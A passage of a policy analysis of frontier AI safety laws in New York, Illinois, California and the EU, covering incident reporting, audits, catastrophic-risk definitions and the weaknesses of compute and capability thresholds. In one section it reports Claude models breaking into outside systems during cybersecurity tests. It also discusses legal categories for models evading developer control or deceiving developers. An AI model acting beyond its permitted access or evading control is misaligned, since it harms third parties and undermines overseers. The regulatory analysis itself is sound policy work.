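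Other differences matter more. A developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. The state is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with this office. The statement names the developer's significant owners and contacts for officials. The developer must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This is a form of registration, because the office does not have to approve the model.

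New York's new office can also write rules, so it could eventually make a vague duty more specific without going back to the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports, but its rule-making power under SB 53 extends only to accepting federal reporting standards in place of the state's own. But New York dropped the whistleblower protections that were in its original bill, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

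Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It is the first in the country to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Whistleblower protections and a registration duty like New York's take effect in January 2027. The framework and audit requirements take effect a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

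Under the version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

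The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, the most important of which is to follow a framework that the developer itself wrote. A company with weak commitments could therefore pass every year. Even so, an auditor who reads the unredacted files may notice that a company tested a model less thoroughly than it implied, which outsiders currently have almost no way to find out.

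George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center regards the three state laws as an intentionally coordinated set, with California providing the transparency rules, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audits. It finds the combined result surprisingly close to the EU's system. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws a de facto national standard, because a developer is unlikely to keep its best model out of three such large states. The laws do resemble the EU's system in procedure, but not in penalties. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million, and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion.

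### What the laws count as harm

The three states share a definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

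The oversight requirement excludes some very destructive events. If a criminal gang directed a model through every step of shutting down a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

Discrimination doesn't meet either part of the definition. Suppose an employer built its hiring tool on the frontier model from the second test case, and the tool wrongly rejected a hundred thousand qualified women. The rejections wouldn't kill anyone or damage property, and the losses would come from many separate decisions. Unfair rejection also isn't a kind of conduct the definition lists.

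The laws exclude most misinformation for the same reasons. The candidate's cloned voice in the fourth test case might change the result of an election without causing any injury or property damage in the statutory sense. Purely financial deception can also fall outside the definition. A fabricated news report that cut a company's market value by $5 billion would not qualify, because the laws do not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. The main exception is fraud, because the definition includes "theft by false pretense". A model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident, without human supervision, would meet it.

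Legislators left these harms out on purpose. SB 53 and the other two laws add to existing legal duties, so an employer whose tool discriminates is still liable under civil rights law. However, the narrow definition limits what developers must tell the public about their work. In the framework these laws require, a company must explain how it would stop its model from helping to make nerve gas, but it doesn't have to say whether anyone has tested the model for racial bias.

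The EU's definition of systemic risk is much wider. It includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, with no minimum number of victims. But the risk must be specific to the most capable models and able to spread at scale, and the Code of Practice applies the definition even more narrowly.

Harmful manipulation is the closest of the Code's four compulsory risks to misinformation. It means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that could hold a tailored political conversation with each of a million voters would be a clear example of this risk. The cloned voice probably wouldn't be covered, because few voice generators take close to 10^25 FLOP to train.

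Risks to fundamental rights are not among the four. A signatory has to consider them when it looks for other systemic risks, but it decides for itself whether it has found any. It has a good argument that bias against job applicants doesn't qualify, because small models also discriminate and the problem is hardly specific to the most capable ones. The Act deals with hiring mainly through separate rules on high-risk uses.

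The EU's duty to report incidents covers more kinds of harm than its duty to assess risks. A "serious incident" can be a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to one person, to property or to the environment. CSIS lists the Code's deadlines, which depend on the type of incident. A company has two days to report a major disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

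It is not entirely clear how this works for models. The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, but the duty to report falls on the company that made the underlying model. That company may never learn that a customer's product rejected someone unlawfully. And if thieves stole the weights of an unreleased model, there might be no system for the definition to apply to. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a purely literal reading could defeat the purpose of the duty, and that EU courts consider a provision's aims and context as well as its words. This is a reasonable prediction of how courts would read the Act, but it does not bind them.

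### The record so far

Developers have published the documents that California's law, SB 53, requires. Anthropic, for example, released a compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document. The law's effect is harder to tell because, as the legislature noted, the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The legislature objected only that the reporting was inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. CSIS cites two assessments of those voluntary efforts. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. In a separate tracker of promises that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Repeating either assessment on the documents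 published since January 2026 would give better evidence of the law's effect than counting frameworks.

It isn't clear how many developers the thresholds cover. CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 in Epoch AI's public data in May 2026. It concluded that the state laws would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That is almost certainly too few, since developers rarely publish their training compute. Anthropic has no model among the three but evidently thinks the law applies to it.

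The best-known accusation of a breach came in February 2026. *Fortune* reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined such abilities with long-range autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied. The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, and because the developer drafts the rule it must follow, any ambiguity is likely to help the developer.

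As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet paid a penalty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so the lack of penalties in Europe means little. Staffing may also limit enforcement there. The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, and many of them work on research, innovation and other parts of the Act.

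Nobody outside government knows how many incidents developers have reported in California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary until 1 January 2027. That summary will be anonymous and aggregated. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The count may well be low, because few events qualify. In 2026, several developers' models broke into real computer systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Four incidents at Anthropic show how the definition works. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity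 tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm must be reported only if it reaches the scale of a catastrophic risk. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. So a model can break into a stranger's computers without its developer having to tell the state. Anthropic disclosed the incidents anyway. Under the EU's Code, a break-in like this might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have had to report within five days.

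These events weaken the case for relying on disclosure alone, though they don't refute it. John Bailey makes that case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The hacks partly support more transparency, since a wider definition of an incident would have covered them. Moses, by contrast, wants outside evaluators to work within the companies, because he thinks developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information.

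California is already reconsidering its approach. On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). By Moses's account, he asked for recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown. SB 1047 had included shutdown and compulsory audits. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on two audit laws, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029.

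The Governor of California announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026). Making them binding will probably take new legislation. California bills normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent.

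## Where training compute stops tracking risk

A safety law helps only if its duties fall on models that could do serious damage. A compute threshold can miss dangerous models or cover models that pose no special danger. Critics predicted both failures before the EU or state laws imposed any duties on developers.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, called the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). President Biden's order was then still in force, and the EU had just adopted the AI Act. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* condenses her argument for policymakers.

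She argued mainly that the link between compute and performance was changing too fast for a fixed threshold. Developers were getting more out of the same compute by cleaning their training data, fine-tuning, and letting models compute for longer when they answer. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. Researchers were also bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could say whether 10^25 or 10^26 was the right figure, and neither government had justified its choice. No public model had yet reached 10^26, but toxic text and leaks of private training data were already problems in far smaller models.

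The examples prove less than they seem to because they compare parameter counts rather than training compute. A small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a large one. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, used more than GPT-3. The examples also compare models from 2024 with models from 2022 and 2023, which shows that methods improved but not that compute had stopped mattering among models of the same age. Hooker's point about time has held up better. If the relationship between compute and risk keeps shifting, a threshold written into law will soon be wrong, and it can be too high for some models and too low for others at the same time.

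### A fixed threshold covers more models each year

Developers train a few models near the largest scale and many more below it, so a fixed threshold covers more models as the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its median scenario that the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, they would be about 2,000 times bigger after five years, and a threshold that only one or two companies could reach at the start would cover models well behind the frontier.

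*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 to build scenarios for how the models released up to 2028 would be spread across levels of training compute, then counted how many exceeded each threshold.

In its own forecast, Epoch AI projects the cost of the largest computing cluster, calculates how many operations that cluster could perform in a training run, and assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum as it has been in the past. Its median forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if AI becomes very profitable for many companies.

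These forecasts are hard to check because few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI's list of public models above 10^25, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries, plus 22 models that might belong on it. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. Eight have no figure, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25, but CSIS later counted it among models above 10^26.

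When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9×10^24, which would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold of 10^25. The public count of models above 10^26 FLOP is well short of the 30 that Epoch AI projected, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap is due to secrecy.

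The growing number of covered models matters most in the EU, which has no revenue test to exempt smaller developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began. At that size, Kumar and Manning's forecast would mean between three and nine models per person. The burden is lighter than that ratio suggests, because developers do much of the work and many of the models would be old or closely related. Even so, having 200 models to oversee makes it harder for a regulator to notice a risky one.

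A threshold set relative to the largest run so far, for example at a tenth of it, would avoid most of this growth in the number of models covered. Kumar and Manning found that such a threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, so the threshold would now be 5×10^25, five times the EU figure and half the US one. Hooker had suggested a similar threshold, set at a percentile of the models released that year, but a developer can't know before training where its model will rank. A fraction of the largest past run is easier to plan around, but only if someone can establish how much compute that run used.

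### The same ability for less compute

Better model designs, data and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C/r^t after t years. If r is 3, an ability that needs 10^26 operations now will need about 1.1×10^25 in two years. About five weeks later, a developer could train a model with that ability without passing even the EU's threshold.

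Researchers disagree widely about r:

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly fall | Compute for a 10^26 ability after two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's experiments | 1.6-fold | 3.9×10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.4×10^25 | 2.3 years |
| Worked example | 3-fold | 1.1×10^25 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, one of its estimates | 5-fold | 4×10^24 | 1.4 years |
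| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 60-fold | 2.8×10^22 | 7 months |

The 2.7-fold figure comes from a 2024 study, which found that the pre-training compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relied on that study in October 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, estimates between 4-fold and 8-fold, depending on which models it uses for calibration.

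The lowest and highest estimates measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the newest measurement, 1.6-fold a year with the model's size and the amount of data held fixed. That leaves out whatever developers gain by choosing a better size or using more data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead measures how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of ability fell. MIRI is a non-profit that favours strict limits on advanced AI, and its headline figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels. But its measure is closer to what a regulator needs, because a threshold fails when anyone reaches a dangerous ability with less compute, however they manage it.

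Algorithmic progress may also be too uneven for lawmakers to schedule threshold reductions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. The gains were also much larger at large scales than at small ones. An average gain of threefold a year could therefore reflect several years of little progress followed by a sudden jump.

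*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. At that extreme, one company could do with 1.6×10^24 operations what another needs 10^26 to do. Even among the largest models, compute doesn't determine which is most capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

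Defenders of thresholds reasonably reply that new abilities still tend to appear first in the models with the most compute. Transformer made this argument in 2024, and *Secret Sauce* supports it. Over the period the paper covers, training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the efficiency improvements that all developers shared came to a factor of 7.5. A compute threshold can therefore identify the first developers to reach an ability, but not those who reach it later with much less compute.

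How long that takes depends heavily on r. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the worrying case, in which models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons and novices can afford to train such models themselves shortly afterwards. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. A card that sustains 10^14 operations a second performs about 3×10^21 in a year. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, an ability that initially takes 10^26 operations would come within reach of one such card in a little over nine years. At MIRI's rate, it would take two and a half years.

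### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek soon provided a real example. According to its technical report, the V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 3.3×10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further in reasoning, and reported that R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained o1 with more than 10^25 operations. R1's extra training would have had to use about twice as much compute as V3's original training to reach that figure.

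Neither V3 nor R1 would count as a frontier model under the state laws. In the EU, the heavier duties would apply to either model only if the Commission designated it individually.

The case also fits the defenders' reply, because OpenAI released a preview of o1 four months before R1 came out. A law with a threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered OpenAI, the first developer to reach this level of reasoning. Four months' warning is useful for patching software, but much too short for tasks such as building up stocks of a new vaccine. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so nobody could withdraw the model once people had downloaded it.

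### Models made from other models

A small model learns more per token from a larger model's answers than from ordinary text. Compute thresholds capture little of this advantage, as the third test case, the distilled model, shows. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on the trillion tokens of private text that the trillion-parameter model wrote in the earlier example. The training takes 1.8×10^23 operations. The Commission would add the 2×10^24 operations used to write the text, but the total of about 2.2×10^24 is still less than a quarter of the EU threshold. If the state laws don't count the operations used to write the text, the total is less than a five-hundredth of their threshold.

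DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. It reported that one with 32 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

When a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, the larger model has usually passed the threshold already, so its developer has had to assess the risks. This works reasonably well if one company makes both models and the assessment covers the smaller one, but badly if an outsider collects the answers, because the outsider has no obligations under the compute-based rules and may fine-tune the smaller model to remove the original's safeguards. In other cases the larger model was itself below the threshold, as R1 was, so the rules didn't require an assessment of either model.

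### Reasoning models and inference compute

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, and the EU and state laws count the compute used for that training toward their thresholds. None of the laws counts inference compute, the computation the finished model uses to answer, although using more of it can make the same model considerably more capable.

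Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that increasing inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26. Someone has to pay for the extra computation for each answer. If an ordinary answer costs a cent, one that uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute costs between one and ten dollars. That would be too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but it wouldn't deter a criminal who needs one good answer about a bank's software.

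Hooker warned about this in July 2024, two months before OpenAI previewed o1, and later models have borne out this part of her essay most clearly. Epoch AI can't use its benchmark method to estimate the training compute of o1 or o3, because the extra inference compute changes the relationship between training and scores. It thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o4-mini, probably used less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled models when it measures how ability depends on training compute. The correlation that justifies a compute threshold is therefore most reliable for models that are trained from scratch and run without extra inference compute, and a growing share of capable models don't fit that description.

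Adding inference compute to the legal total, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend, would make compute much less useful as a trigger, because a developer can't know before training how much compute customers will later use for each answer. A regulator can address part of the problem by requiring developers to test their models with a large amount of inference compute. But those tests are compulsory only for models that have passed the threshold or that the Commission has designated.

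### Gaps in the definitions

Hooker also complained that the laws didn't define the operations they counted. Pistillo and Villalobos examined the resulting gaps while Executive Order 14110 was in force. They worried that developers could use heavy fine-tuning, reuse or enlargement of an existing model, distillation, or more inference compute to make a model more capable without adding to its official training compute. They quoted the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that a threshold gives developers a reason to stay under it without making their models any less dangerous. Companies also make small models because they are cheaper to run, so a model just below a threshold isn't evidence of evasion.

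Later rules have closed some of these gaps by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and, in the EU, the compute used to train reused weights. The gaps involving distillation and inference remain.

For distillation and similar methods, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest multiplying a model's training compute by up to ten to account for the compute saved. In the earlier example, this would raise the small model's EU total from 2.2×10^24 to 2.2×10^25, above the threshold. The model would still fall far short of being a frontier model in California. The multiplier is also rough because, as they acknowledge, the experiments behind such estimates weren't designed to measure savings. Applying it to every distilled model could put many harmless ones above the threshold.

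The EU's power to designate individual models is a better safeguard. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that distilling a model to get below 10^25 FLOP may not work, because the European Commission can classify it by its benchmark performance. The Commission has added that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. However, someone first has to notice the model and gather the evidence. California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent power.

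### Which way to move the EU's number

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it can adopt without going through the full legislative process. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers provide ways both to update a threshold's value and to replace what it measures.

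In a document dated 20 January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August, when the duties for general-purpose models began, but gave no new figure (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, published by the regulatory news service MLex). By July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Epoch AI's estimates put two models from the French company Mistral just above the current threshold, at 1.1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25.

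Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption of systemic risk. *AI Act Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, called for regular revisions and, in the long term, a capability-based approach. That autumn the German government asked for criteria beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. There was wide agreement that 10^25 was out of date, but less on what should replace it.

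Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, but they call for opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, so smaller companies pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Growth in the largest training runs is an even stronger reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models.

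The table assumes that 10^25 was the right threshold in 2023 and shows what it would have to be three years later for each of three aims. The calculations use the threefold rate from the worked example, a doubling every 2.1 years in the computation a dollar buys, and fivefold yearly growth in the largest runs.

| What the threshold should keep constant | Figure after three years |
|---|---|
| The level of ability it covers | 3.7×10^23 |
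| The cost of reaching it | 2.7×10^25 |
| The distance behind the largest training run | 1.25×10^27 |

The highest figure is about 3,400 times the lowest. No single threshold can serve both aims, and updating it more often doesn't help, because the gap widens every year. Lowering it to 3.7×10^23 would also be impractical. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23, and most of them had no capabilities that a regulator needs to examine.

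Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on what the law is meant to prevent. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as those models improve. Under this definition, a model can stop posing systemic risk because others have overtaken it, even though its capabilities haven't changed. The state laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage, and a model that could help someone kill 50 people in 2025 can still do so in 2027, unless defences have improved. That favours lowering the threshold, or at least keeping it where it is. Raising it is safer in the EU than it would be in California, because the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the new threshold.

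Heim and Koessler want more research on "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in efficiency. This would address the decline in the compute needed to reach a given ability, although the table of estimates shows how uncertain the adjustment would be.

The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 listed reviewing the compute threshold as a priority for the year and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. As of December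 2026, the threshold is still 10^25.

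## Capability, company size and other triggers

A compute threshold only estimates what a model can do. A law could instead apply to any model with a specific ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, or to companies that spend or earn above a set amount. These triggers avoid some of the errors of a compute threshold but introduce others. In 2026 the US government adopted one of these triggers after a model proved unusually good at hacking.

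### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computing resources that went into a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, such as the ability to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a regulator might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

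Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best of the three in theory, because they limit what society cares about and measure different dangers in the same units. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. The researchers therefore recommend using compute to select models for scrutiny, capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards, and risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

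Some invented numbers show how that last step would work. Suppose a government accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model's help leads to a successful biological attack, and 100 people a year would try to use it for such an attack. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in a million. If safeguards stop 99 of the 100, the model may raise the remaining person's chance by 1 in 10,000, so the developer can release a more capable model. But no test can detect an effect as small as 1 in a million, and nobody knows how many people would try. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely that was, which can make a capability threshold stricter than it needs to be.

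### From test to safeguard at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets capability thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting important software vulnerabilities. OpenAI tests for this with hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. A model has to do well on all three to count as High, but OpenAI does not treat good results as proof, so its staff still have to judge whether the model qualifies.

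OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. In February 2026 it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from end to end. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use automatically, and limited some advanced abilities to vetted security professionals.

The Midas Project's complaint about this release was about which safeguards the rating required. A legislature that wrote such a threshold into law would have to specify in advance which results show that a model has the ability and what the developer must then do, or let a regulator decide.

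### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a capability trigger as well as its better-known compute presumption. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (Springlex's annotated copy of the law includes this definition under *Annex XIII*). Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has such capabilities. But the Act names no benchmark or passing score, so a developer below 10^25 FLOP has no official score to compare its results with. The Commission can add benchmarks the same way it can change the compute threshold, but the article still contained none in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

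The Commission can also designate a particular model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission must make an overall assessment using the seven criteria annexed to the Act and reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. Some concern the resources behind the model: its number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, and its training compute, which the Commission may also infer from cost, time or energy use. Others concern what the model can do, based on the kinds of input and output it handles (biological sequences are specifically mentioned) and its test results, including how many tasks it can do without extra training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

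The last two criteria are the model's impact on the EU market and its number of registered end users. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must presume that the market impact is high once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Meeting that criterion doesn't by itself establish systemic risk.

The distilled model in the third test case is well below the compute threshold. If it performed nearly as well as the model it was distilled from, and 12,000 European businesses used it, the Commission would have good grounds to designate it. If it had only a few hundred users, the Commission would have to rely on test results, and someone would have to run those tests first.

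### A general score as a legal threshold

A legislature that wanted a capability threshold as simple as the 10^26 compute threshold could use a general score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index exists because single benchmarks eventually stop distinguishing the best models from one another. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum.

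Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope, a, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark results alone, without using training compute, and fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

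The table shows how saturation affects two benchmarks of equal difficulty (D = 145.4). The expected scores at 140 and 150 come from Epoch AI, and the other two were calculated with the formula.

| Benchmark | Slope | ECI 140 | ECI 150 | ECI 164 | ECI 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | 82% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | 98% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI clearly separates a model at 140 on Epoch AI's index from one at 150, but between 164 and 174 the expected ARC-AGI score rises by less than two percentage points. The index can keep distinguishing stronger models only if somebody keeps writing harder tests. Epoch AI gives a model an index value only if at least four of its test scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. A model that scored above 90 percent on almost every test would therefore have no value, and a law based on the index would not cover it.

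The choice of test also affects which models a capability threshold covers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index at release, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A legal threshold of 165 would have covered only OpenAI's model under the general index and only Anthropic's under the software index. The software index is probably more relevant to a law about cyberattacks, but it measures programming, not hacking.

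A model's value can also change after its release, because Epoch AI periodically updates the results behind the index. GPT-6 Astra's value had risen from 166 to 169 by November. A threshold of 168 would have brought the model under the law after it was already on sale. Each value except the two fixed ones has an uncertainty range, so a statute would have to specify whether the middle or one end of the range counts.

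A capability threshold would also have to specify the test conditions, because they affect the score. A reasoning model scores higher when it uses more computation to answer, and Epoch AI's data list the setting next to the model's name, as in "GPT-5 mini (medium)". Better prompts and tools raise scores too. If the law fixed a modest setting, a model could stay below the threshold in the test and exceed it when a customer paid for more computation. If the law required the highest achievable score, no developer could be sure it had reached it.

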